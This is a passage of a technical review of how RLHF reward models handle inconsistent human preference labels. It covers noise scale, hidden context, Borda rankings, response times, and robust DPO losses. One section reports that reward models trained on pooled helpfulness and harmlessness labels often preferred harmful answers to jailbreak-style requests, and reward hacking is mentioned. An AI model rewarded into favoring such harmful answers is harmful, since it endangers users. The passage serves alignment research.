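Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two exactly opposite and one unrelated, and each user made one choice. Three-way choices raised their method's accuracy for the opposites from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, though accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. Training with the true personality labels gave 76.0 and 77.3 percent for the opposites, so recovering a mixture in practice is much harder than proving it possible.

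Two-way comparisons can also work if each person makes enough of them. A person's choice rates on sufficiently varied pairs determine their weights, but more features require more pairs.

Even with three-way choices, labelers still need to be asked the same questions more than once. If each labeler switched at random between liking short summaries and liking long ones, a single round of choices would look the same as one from two groups with stable preferences. The logit rule also fixes in advance how people make errors, so the method assumes part of the answer about noise.

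### Votes and average rewards

Some developers may care less about why labels vary than about which response is better on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't settle this either. No method using only these comparisons is guaranteed to rank responses correctly by their average reward over all types of people. The result applies when there are at least two responses and two types, and when the chance of choosing a response changes continuously with the reward gap, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model.

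The reason is that votes partly hide how strongly people feel. Each population in this table follows the Bradley–Terry model and gives A about 60 percent of the votes:

| Population | One person reverses | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 0.41 in favor of A |
| 75% pick A 80% of the time, 25% almost never do (gap of −6) | 24% | 0.46 in favor of B |
| 50% pick A 95% of the time, 50% pick it 25% of the time | 24% | 0.92 in favor of A |

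In the middle population, a quarter of people prefer B so strongly that they outweigh the majority, who mildly prefer A, but their votes count no more than anyone else's. The last two populations also have nearly the same reversal rate, so a measure of persistent disagreement can't show which response has the higher average reward.

Shirali and colleagues also show that no estimator from a broad class, which covers most practical methods, can learn from anonymous data how much reward gaps vary across types. Linking just two labels from each person makes an approximate estimate possible:

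variance of reward gaps ≈ variance of choice probabilities / (slope of σ at the average gap)²

The numerator is τ/4 if nobody tosses coins, so this formula uses the same information as Saravanan and colleagues' repeats. The two linked labels can concern different pairs, because a model trained on them can predict how one person would answer the same question twice. The formula is an approximation that works best when people's reward gaps are similar. In the middle population above, the true variance is about 10.2, but the formula gives about 2.1, even if we know the average gap.

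More repeats can determine the average itself. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that a person's reward gap is the log of their odds of choosing A, which can be written as an endless sum. If p is that person's chance of choosing A, then

reward gap = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + ...

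With d independent answers from each person, we can estimate the first d terms without bias. The first term is A's lead in the votes. The second is always half of the first, so new information about the average begins with the third answer. If Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that matters, the number of answers needed from each person grows in proportion to log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of answers, whereas averaging each person's best-fitting reward gap can require four times as many.

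The number of judgments needed from each person can still be large when some preferences are very strong. If we sum the terms for both groups in the middle population, the estimated average favors A until each person has judged the pair about 40 times.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same known level of noise and that repeated answers are independent, which is hard to believe when someone is judging the same pair for the fortieth time. Existing data fall far short of what the method needs. Aiyer and Shao note that a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

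Stronger assumptions about the population can reduce the need for repeats. El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, report a method that uses pairwise comparisons to rank responses consistently by average reward "under mild assumptions." This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the populations in the table produce the same anonymous votes but differ in which response is better. Any method that uses only those votes must therefore rule out some of those populations in advance.

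### Response times

Response times can supply some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person's impression of the two responses starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting toward the one they prefer at a speed v that reflects their reward gap. They choose A when the impression reaches a boundary b, or B when it reaches −b.

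The chance of choosing A is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv. The average decision time is b × tanh(bv)/v, so a stronger drift reaches a boundary sooner:

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Average time, compared with a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

Slow choices therefore suggest a small gap. In the 60–40 example, identical labelers with a gap of 0.41 would take about twice as long as two camps with gaps of 4 and −4. But the identical labelers would be only about 1 percent faster than people with no preference, so response times are much more useful for detecting firm camps than for separating noise from indifference.

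Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average reward gap, even if each anonymous labeler makes only one choice. Their estimator gives fast choices more weight. In the population where a minority strongly prefers B, the minority's B votes would come more than twice as fast as the majority's votes and would therefore count for more. Shirali and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out because it doesn't cover data on response times.

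The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, meaning they are equally cautious. Suppose a careful labeler's boundary is twice as far away as a hurried labeler's. The careful labeler could choose A 98 percent of the time and still take nearly twice as long as the hurried labeler takes with no preference. Comparing their times would wrongly suggest that the careful labeler cares less.

The basic model also counts only the time spent deciding, so time spent reading long AI responses could make strong preferences look weak. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for differences in caution. Their tests used simulated data and a dataset of choices between rewards at different times, not AI responses. They also note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

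Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use response times to infer only which option someone prefers, not how strongly. The test for cyclic preferences described earlier relies on the same approach. This approach requires fewer assumptions about how people decide, but it still assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

That assumption is likely to fail for people with no opinion. Someone asked to compare two replies to "Hello" may click one immediately because nothing is at stake, and the model would infer a strong preference from the quick click. Repeating some pairs would help catch this, since a labeler who chooses quickly but often reverses probably has no strong preference.

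## What happens to the reward scale when the reading is wrong?

Most preference datasets lack the extra data needed to distinguish noise, indifference and heterogeneity, but developers can fit Bradley–Terry rewards to them anyway. If the labels varied for a reason the model doesn't account for, the reward gaps may be too small, too large or reversed, and training will still use them.

### Measuring reward in units of noise

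The usual Bradley–Terry formula leaves out a quantity that developers set to 1, often without mentioning it. This is the noise scale, s:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s)

The labels depend only on the reward gap divided by the noise scale s. A careful labeler with a gap of 1 chooses A as often as a distracted one with a gap of 2 and twice the noise. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a pair that labelers judge correctly 90 percent of the time. If the noise doubles, they judge it correctly only 75 percent of the time, the same as if the gap had halved.

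The reward gets its scale only from noise in people's choices. Someone who never made a mistake would choose response A over B every time, whether A's reward was higher by 0.1 or by 10, so their choices would show that A was better but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many noisy comparisons from one person would reveal that person's rewards up to an added constant.

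Consumer choice researchers faced this problem long before RLHF. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that two datasets with identical tastes but unequal noise will produce weights of different sizes. Suppose labels on coding answers give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, while labels on medical answers give them weights of 1 and 0.5. The medical labelers may have the same tastes and twice the noise. Swait and Louviere proposed testing whether a single scaling factor can explain such a difference. If the medical weights were 1 and 1 instead, no single factor could explain the difference, so the tastes would have to differ.

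Anything that affects choices but is missing from the model also counts as noise. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces an argument by Yatchew and Griliches (1985) about such omissions. Suppose labelers care about both accuracy and formality, which are unrelated in the data, and the model includes only accuracy. The effect of formality joins the noise, and the estimated weight on accuracy shrinks by the factor

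1 / √(1 + v/3.29)

where v is the variance that formality adds to the reward gap and 3.29 is the variance of the logistic noise.

Cramer checked this by simulating 3,000 choices 100 times, with v equal to 3.29. The formula predicts that the weight will shrink to about 0.7 of its true size, and the average estimate was 0.66. The estimate fell to 0.61 when the omitted factor took only two values, each half the time, as it might with two hidden groups of labelers. But the model's estimate of the included factor's average effect on people's choices stayed the same. A reward model can therefore describe the labels correctly while its rewards are on a different scale from the labelers' own.

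Some labelers can also be noisier than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is variety in noise, because some people choose more randomly, which shrinks all their estimated weights by the same proportion. If a labeler's weights are all half as large as a colleague's, the labeler may care half as much about everything or be twice as noisy, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

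The ambiguity does no harm if only the relative weights matter. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) estimates how much a user values each of several qualities, then blends specialized models in those proportions. It requires the weights to add up to 1 and estimates the noise separately. This sets the scale by convention, which is enough for choosing proportions. In RLHF, the scale itself matters because the size of the reward gaps affects how far training moves the model.

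### What each misreading does to a gap

Suppose labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, but something flips 10 percent of their answers at random. A developer who doesn't know about the flips will fit these gaps:

| True gap | Chose A before flips | Chose A after flips | Fitted gap | Share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 | 71% |
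| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 2.19 | 27% |

Random flips shrink large gaps most because they keep A from winning more than 90 percent of the time, which limits the fitted gap to log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. As a result, a disastrous response can look only slightly worse than a bad one. Doubling the noise scale, by contrast, would have halved every gap.

Flips never change which response in a pair is ahead on average, but they can change a ranking that depends on indirect comparisons. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 0, and labelers compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fit puts A 2.19 above D. It also puts B 1.42 above C and C 2.05 above D, so B is 3.46 above D (the gaps are rounded) and ranks above A.

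In the crowd where 20 labelers prefer A and 80 are indifferent and toss a coin, the 60–40 vote gives a gap of 0.41, which describes nobody in the crowd. A developer who identifies the 80 and drops them has 20 votes for A and none for B. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the gap the developer actually gets depends on when training stops or how strongly it penalizes large rewards. If one of the 20 had chosen B by mistake, the gap would have been log(19/1), or 2.94.

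Recording the 80 people who had no preference as ties doesn't necessarily help. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, as in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 project, A gets 20 votes plus 40 from the ties, which makes it 60 to 40, and the gap is 0.41 again. If the developer drops the ties instead, the same answers produce an infinite gap, because A has all 20 of the remaining votes.

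If the labelers hold opposing preferences, the fitted gap can have the wrong sign. Suppose 60 percent of them have a gap of −2 between A and B, and the other 40 percent have a gap of +6. The average is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6, or +1.2 in favor of A. But A's share of the votes is

0.6 × σ(−2) + 0.4 × σ(6) = 0.47

which gives a fitted gap of about −0.12 in favor of B. The people who prefer A already choose it 99.8 percent of the time, so if their gap were 60 instead of 6, the average would rise to 22.8 but the fitted gap would still be −0.11.

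More noise would help here. If everyone's noise doubled, the gaps would act like −1 and +3, A would win 54 percent of the votes, and the fitted gap would be positive. Noisier choices are closer to proportional to the strength of the preference, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones. But each vote would carry less information, so the developer would need more of them.

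Cyclic data can erase the gaps between rewards altogether. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority, as with the adviser who always picked the nearest place. No response has an overall advantage, so the fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same rewards to three responses that nobody can choose between. The average loss is little warning either, at 0.69 compared with 0.64 for a model that predicted the two-thirds majorities perfectly.

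### Why the fitted order follows average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain these results with a general theorem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is, what mood they are in, or which instructions they received. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of beating another response:

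Borda count of A = average of P(A over X), over all the alternatives X

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival ranked below them. At the minimum loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each response matches the one in the data. A response with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. The proof also includes a small penalty on large rewards, which prevents infinite gaps like the one the 20 unanimous labelers produced.

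The theorem assumes that labelers compare all pairs equally often and that the model can assign any reward to any response. Real datasets often have only one pair per request, and a neural network has to generalize from one request to another, so these assumptions hold only approximately in practice.

If the noise reading is right, the fitted order, which is the Borda order, usually matches the order of average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does when hidden context adds independent random noise with the same distribution to every response. But the two orders can differ when hidden context affects some responses more than others. In their simulation, each option had a value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth that value to everyone, while options above 0.8 were worth double to half of the people and nothing to the rest. An option at 0.9 was worth 0.9 on average,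 but it won only half of its comparisons, the same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The fitted rewards closely followed the win rates, not the averages.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the human harm with a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 percent vote against mentioning the grants, the fitted reward gap is −1.39, however much the information would help the other 20 percent. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous, so average reward isn't necessarily the better goal.

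The researchers also tested what happens when labelers answer different questions. In a public Anthropic dataset, some labelers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then checked how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on requests designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

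| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost little helpfulness but preferred the harmful response nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. Almost any way of averaging the two sets of labels would produce some compromise, so these figures don't confirm the Borda theorem specifically, but they show that pooling answers to two questions can affect safety. The paper proposes learning a range of possible rewards for each response to detect such cases.

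### The choice of alternatives can change the winner

A response's average win rate depends on what it competes against. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to alternatives that don't all appear equally often and give an example with two equally large groups of users:

| Response | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

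When C makes up 2 percent of the responses in the data and the rest divide evenly between A and B, B ranks first. Raising C's share to 4 percent puts A first. B beats A only 50.2 percent of the time, but A beats C 57 percent of the time and B beats C 52 percent of the time, so a few more comparisons with C are enough to change the ranking. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

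For the same users, with all three responses equally common, doubling the noise makes B rank first instead of A. The order can change because the users have different rewards. If they all had the same rewards, changing the noise scale would only stretch or shrink the gaps between responses.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much three political groups valued each possible answer, then calculated the Borda ranking. Changing how often the alternatives appeared could alter the ranking on 306 questions (20 percent) and the top answer on 136 (9 percent). For half of the 306, moving less than 23 percent of the weight between alternatives was enough to change the ranking. The data are survey answers rather than judgments of AI responses, and the rewards come from a model, but the result suggests that the problem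 isn't confined to invented examples.

In RLHF, the alternatives usually come from whichever models the developer is testing. Adding a new model to the comparisons could therefore change which of two older responses gets the higher reward, even if labelers never reconsider those two.

### Differences that are hard to see

An even split can also mean that labelers overlooked an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden." Two good translations of a sentence are close. A fluent medical answer with a wrong dose in it may be far worse than its rival, but only a labeler who checks the dose will know. Xing models this by giving each pair its own level of attention:

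log odds of choosing A = default + attention × true gap

The default covers habits such as clicking the left-hand response. With no default, a true gap of 4 and attention of 0.1 give log odds of 0.4, or a 60–40 split. A true gap of 0.4 with full attention gives the same split, so a Bradley–Terry fit assigns both pairs the same small gap.

If attention is the same for every pair, it acts like the noise scale and the fitted rewards are all too large or too small by one factor. Uneven attention can do more damage. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B and B is truly better than C, by one point each. Labelers find it easy to see why B beats C but hard to see what is special about A. Here is the example with the numbers set so that the most noticeable difference has log odds of 2:

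| Pair | True gap | Attention | Share choosing the better one | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 1.11 |

The annotators agree on values and a majority picks the better response in every pair, yet the fitted rewards put B above A, the better response. This happens because the rewards follow the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 64 percent, because B beats C by enough to outweigh its narrow loss to A.

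To check whether a single set of rewards could fit the data, developers can add up the log odds around a cycle of comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total is zero. Here the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. But passing this check doesn't prove that the rewards are right. If labelers consistently favor a familiar format, that preference adds a fixed amount to the reward of each response in that format. The totals stay at zero, and a worse response in the familiar format can still get a higher reward than a better one.

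Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary, so even a better method cannot recover the true rewards from the same choices. Even if there are no defaults and the attention level is known, lower attention means that more labels are needed. To tell which of two responses is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error, a developer needs at least 21 labels if the true reward gap times attention is 0.4, and at least 82 if attention is half as high. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also proves a limit for training on a fixed number of noisy comparisons, which depends on the noise scale relative to how much the true rewards vary.

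Xing looked for the cyclic pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log odds that no single set of scores could fit was 4.2 percent, compared with an average of 2.5 percent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is probably real but small. Using one score per model loses about 0.001 bits of information per vote, after adjusting for chance. Xing cautions that pooling many prompts and voters can create cycles even when every voter is attentive, so the result is evidence against a single scale for these votes but doesn't establish the cause.

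### From reward gaps to trained behavior

In RLHF, a coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it changes the model's odds of writing A instead of B in a simple way:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

With β at 1 and a gap of 0.41, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 1.5. A model that started out equally likely to write either response would write A 60 percent of the time, which matches the votes. With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model writes A 98 percent of the time. This is true for all three crowds that could have produced the 60–40 split, including the one in which 40 people firmly prefer B. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the trained model usually favors A less strongly than these figures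 suggest.

A developer can correct a uniform error in the scale by changing β. If twice the expected noise has halved every reward gap, halving β gives exactly the same trained model as the correct gaps would have with the original β. The developer doesn't need to know the noise level, because trying several values of β and keeping the one whose responses people like best will correct for it.

A single β can't correct for errors that affect some gaps more than others. To offset 10 percent random flips, β must be about half as large for a gap of 4, but about four fifths as large for a gap of 0.5. Noise that varies by subject causes the same problem. Suppose the true gap is 1.2 between two responses about cooking and also between two about taxes, but labelers are three times as noisy about taxes. The fitted gaps are 1.2 for cooking and 0.4 for taxes. With β at 0.4, training multiplies the odds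 of the better cooking answer by 20 and those of the better tax answer by only 2.7. Lowering β strengthens both effects, but the model still learns more about cooking, where the judgments were easier. Correcting this would require a separate β for each subject, and so an estimate of the noise in each.

No value of β can correct a reward gap with the wrong sign. In the population with gaps of −2 and +6, the average reward favors A, but the fitted gap of −0.12 makes B more likely, by a factor of about 3 when β is 0.1. The error shrinks as β rises. Rescaling also leaves the three equal rewards from a cycle equal.

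Changing β has a side effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the β in DPO is really the strength of the penalty divided by the labelers' noise scale. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

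where Δ is how much training has raised the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the loss pushes on it with a force of β/2. A very small β should let the model move far from its starting point, but it also makes the push so weak that the model barely moves.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter language model at several values of β with a fixed learning rate. The model changed most at a β of about 0.002 to 0.003 and less at smaller or larger values. Adjusting the learning rate along with β can partly offset this, and the more sophisticated optimizers in common use hide some of the effect. But a developer who lowers only β to make up for noisy labels may get a model that has learned less.

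### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu measured how the reward scale of real models changes when some training labels are wrong. The training set had 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, and Wu made five versions of it, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained two networks on each version, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. The main measure was the margin, the average reward of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

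According to curves fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3 percent of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at 32.6 percent. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels flipped, and was still above 61 percent with 30 percent flipped. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the shrinking margin.

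This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Random flips move every pair's votes toward an even split, which shrinks the reward margin, but the better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. DeBERTa's predictions also became less confident without becoming confidently wrong. Bradley–Terry fits Gemma's results less well. Flipping a share f of the labels should multiply small margins by 1 − 2f and larger ones by a smaller factor, so every margin should have at least halved once 25 percent of the labels were flipped. Gemma's margin lasted longer, perhaps because of how it was trained or the shape of the fitted curve.

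Random flips shrank the reward scale, and as the labels became less informative, the reward model also relied more on response length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them flipped. Changing β wouldn't undo the added reliance on length.

Wu also flipped 30 percent of the labels, choosing which pairs to flip by their margins. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu concludes that errors on close calls are especially harmful. The result is somewhat surprising, because a wrong label produces the largest gradient on pairs where the reward model is most confident. It is also weak evidence about ordinary noise on close calls, since unsure labelers would get about half of those pairs right, and Wu reversed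 all of them.

In the last experiment, the corrupted reward models chose among 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on the original labels judged their choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 percent. Each corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement, though adding responses to a set can never lower its highest score.

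Picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the rewards, so halving every margin would not have changed the result of this test. The losses must come from responses that the corrupted models ranked in the wrong order. Halving the margins would affect training with a penalty, with the same effect as doubling β, but Wu did not train a language model that way.

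## How should training treat inconsistent labels?

Developers who already have inconsistent labels can change how training uses them. Each method assumes a particular reason for the inconsistency, so a method that helps when labels are inconsistent for one reason can do harm when they are inconsistent for another.

### Correcting for random flips

Suppose random errors flip a share ε of the labels. Label smoothing treats every label as only probably right. If L(A over B) is the usual loss for a labeler who picked A, the smoothed loss is

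(1 − ε) × L(A over B) + ε × L(B over A)

With ε at 0.1, the best gap for a pair with one label is 2.20, whereas the usual loss always favors a larger gap. Smoothing prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

[(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the original labels. The table shows the gaps that each loss produces when each pair has plenty of labels. In the last column, the labelers make no mistakes, but the developer wrongly assumes that 30 percent of the labels are flips.

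| Loss | True gap of 2, 10% flips | Two firm camps, 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Smoothed | 1.07 | 0.16 |
| Corrected | 2.00 | 1.10 |

The corrected loss recovers the true gap when the labels are noisy, but it makes the majority look much larger than it is when the minority labels reflect real preferences. If the developer assumed that 40 percent of labels were flipped, the corrected loss would treat the 60–40 split as unanimous support for A, and the gap that minimizes the loss would be infinite.

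Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses with direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained GPT-2 on 10,000 comparisons to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40 percent of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the average from 0.78 to 0.87, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

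The correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as clean data, or 25 times as many at a 40 percent flip rate. It is also valid only if the developer knows the flip rate and the rate is the same for every pair. Suppose the average rate is 20 percent, but on one easy pair only 5 percent of labels are wrong and 93 percent favor A. The corrected estimate of A's true share is then (0.93 − 0.2)/0.6, or 122 percent, and the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

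The same thing happens whenever a pair has only one label, as most pairs do. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately can keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap, even if the label is wrong. This may be why the method later did worse than ordinary DPO in *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used data with no added flips. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3 percent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark when trained with the corrected loss, against 40.8 percent with ordinary DPO. The researchers didn't test the cause.

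### Weighting labelers by reliability

A single flip rate treats careful and careless labelers alike. RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, estimates a reliability η for each labeler, meaning the chance that one of their labels is correct. If the model currently gives the chosen response a probability p of being better, the label is correct with probability

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

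Training moves p toward w, whereas ordinary DPO moves it toward 1. Each labeler's reliability is then updated to the average w of their labels, and the two steps repeat. If p is 0.05 and the labeler's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.32, so a surprising label from a reliable labeler still has some effect. If the reliability is 0.5, w equals p and the label has no effect.

RE-PO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent on MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 labelers gave each answer. But its results can depend heavily on the settings. In another experiment, with Mistral, ordinary DPO won 28.5 percent of comparisons. RE-PO won 35.5 percent when its starting estimate of every labeler's reliability was 0.9, but only about 31 percent when it was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

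*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML, 2026) uses a more detailed model. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each pair has one true label: A, B or a tie. For each true label, it estimates how often each labeler answers A, B or a tie. A labeler's reliability is their average chance of being correct across the three true labels.

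RGPO drops the pairs that it infers are ties and multiplies the DPO loss for every other pair by

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)]

Here λ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes for A and B, and it ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable labelers gets 0.51.

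Across all models, datasets and measures, RGPO improved on DPO in 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly. With Llama 3 and MultiPref, RGPO had a win rate of 46.6 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 43.7 percent for DPO. With the Qwen2.5 model, RGPO's win rate was lower than DPO's, at 77.1 percent compared with 78.2.

Most of the Llama 3 gain came from the inferred labels. The Arena-Hard score fell by 4.1 points without them and by only 1.2 without the weights. RGPO classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under ordinary vote counting, so it also trained on fewer doubtful pairs. Simply removing the pairs that labelers felt least confident about achieved about half of the full gain, raising the score to 45.2.

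### Careless labelers and consistent minorities

Both methods judge labelers largely by whether they agree with other people, directly or through a model trained on everyone's labels. Suppose one reply is plainly more accurate in 60 percent of pairs, and everyone who reads carefully picks it. In the other 40 percent, the replies differ only in length and most people prefer the shorter one. Compare these two labelers:

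| Labeler | Agrees with the majority | Repeats own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer reply when accuracy is equal | 60% | 100% |
| Clicks at random on 80% of pairs and follows the majority on the rest | 60% | 52% |

A weight based only on overall agreement would be the same for both people. Asking them the same questions again would easily tell them apart (the 52 percent figure depends on the careless labeler skimming different pairs each time). Breaking agreement down by type of pair would also work, but only if the developer thought to check length.

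With a reliability of 0.6, the minority labeler has almost no influence when they disagree with the majority. If the model gives the longer reply a 10 percent chance of being better, their vote for it raises the target only to 14 percent. This matters especially for MultiPref, because Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in that dataset to individual preferences. Huang and colleagues say that the preference their method infers is a statistical summary and needn't be the one objectively correct answer, but labelers who differ from the summary still lose influence.

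The benchmark gains don't show whether this is a problem. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model as the judge, and a method that ignored a minority of users could score higher if the judge favored the answers most users prefer. Some of RGPO's gains also came on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its labelers. Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the record in place of a labeler's identity, so those gains are weak evidence that knowing which labelers are reliable helps.

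A reliability weight can even reverse someone's vote. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this deliberately by giving each labeler a signed weight α:

P(labeler picks A over B) = σ(α × reward gap)

A positive α means the labeler tends to prefer higher rewards, and an α near zero means their answers contain little information. A negative α means they consistently pick the worse option, so training learns from the opposite of their answers. A hostile labeler's answers, once reversed, are as informative as an honest labeler's.

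But changing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all the predictions the same, so we can't tell from the labels alone which side is hostile. The method starts with all rewards at zero and all labelers equally trusted, which lets the majority decide. In simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labelers and one hostile labeler, but never with one reliable and three hostile.

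The researchers also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to sweep an object into a target, again with one hostile labeler in four. The robot succeeded about 85 percent of the time with this method, and almost never with a standard method that gave every labeler equal weight. All the labels were synthetic, and the tasks didn't involve language models.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override a valid minority view. If 60 people always preferred short replies and 40 always preferred long ones, the method would give negative weights to the 40 and count their answers as further support for short replies.

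### Learning from ties and grades

Labelers who are indifferent need a loss that can use a tie. Two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model provide one. The Rao–Kupper model (1967) assumes that people notice a difference only above a threshold, much as in Luce's coffee example:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The Davidson model (1970) instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a constant ν that sets how common ties are:

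P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO. They assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which makes t equal to log 3, or 1.10, and ν equal to 1:

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
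| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

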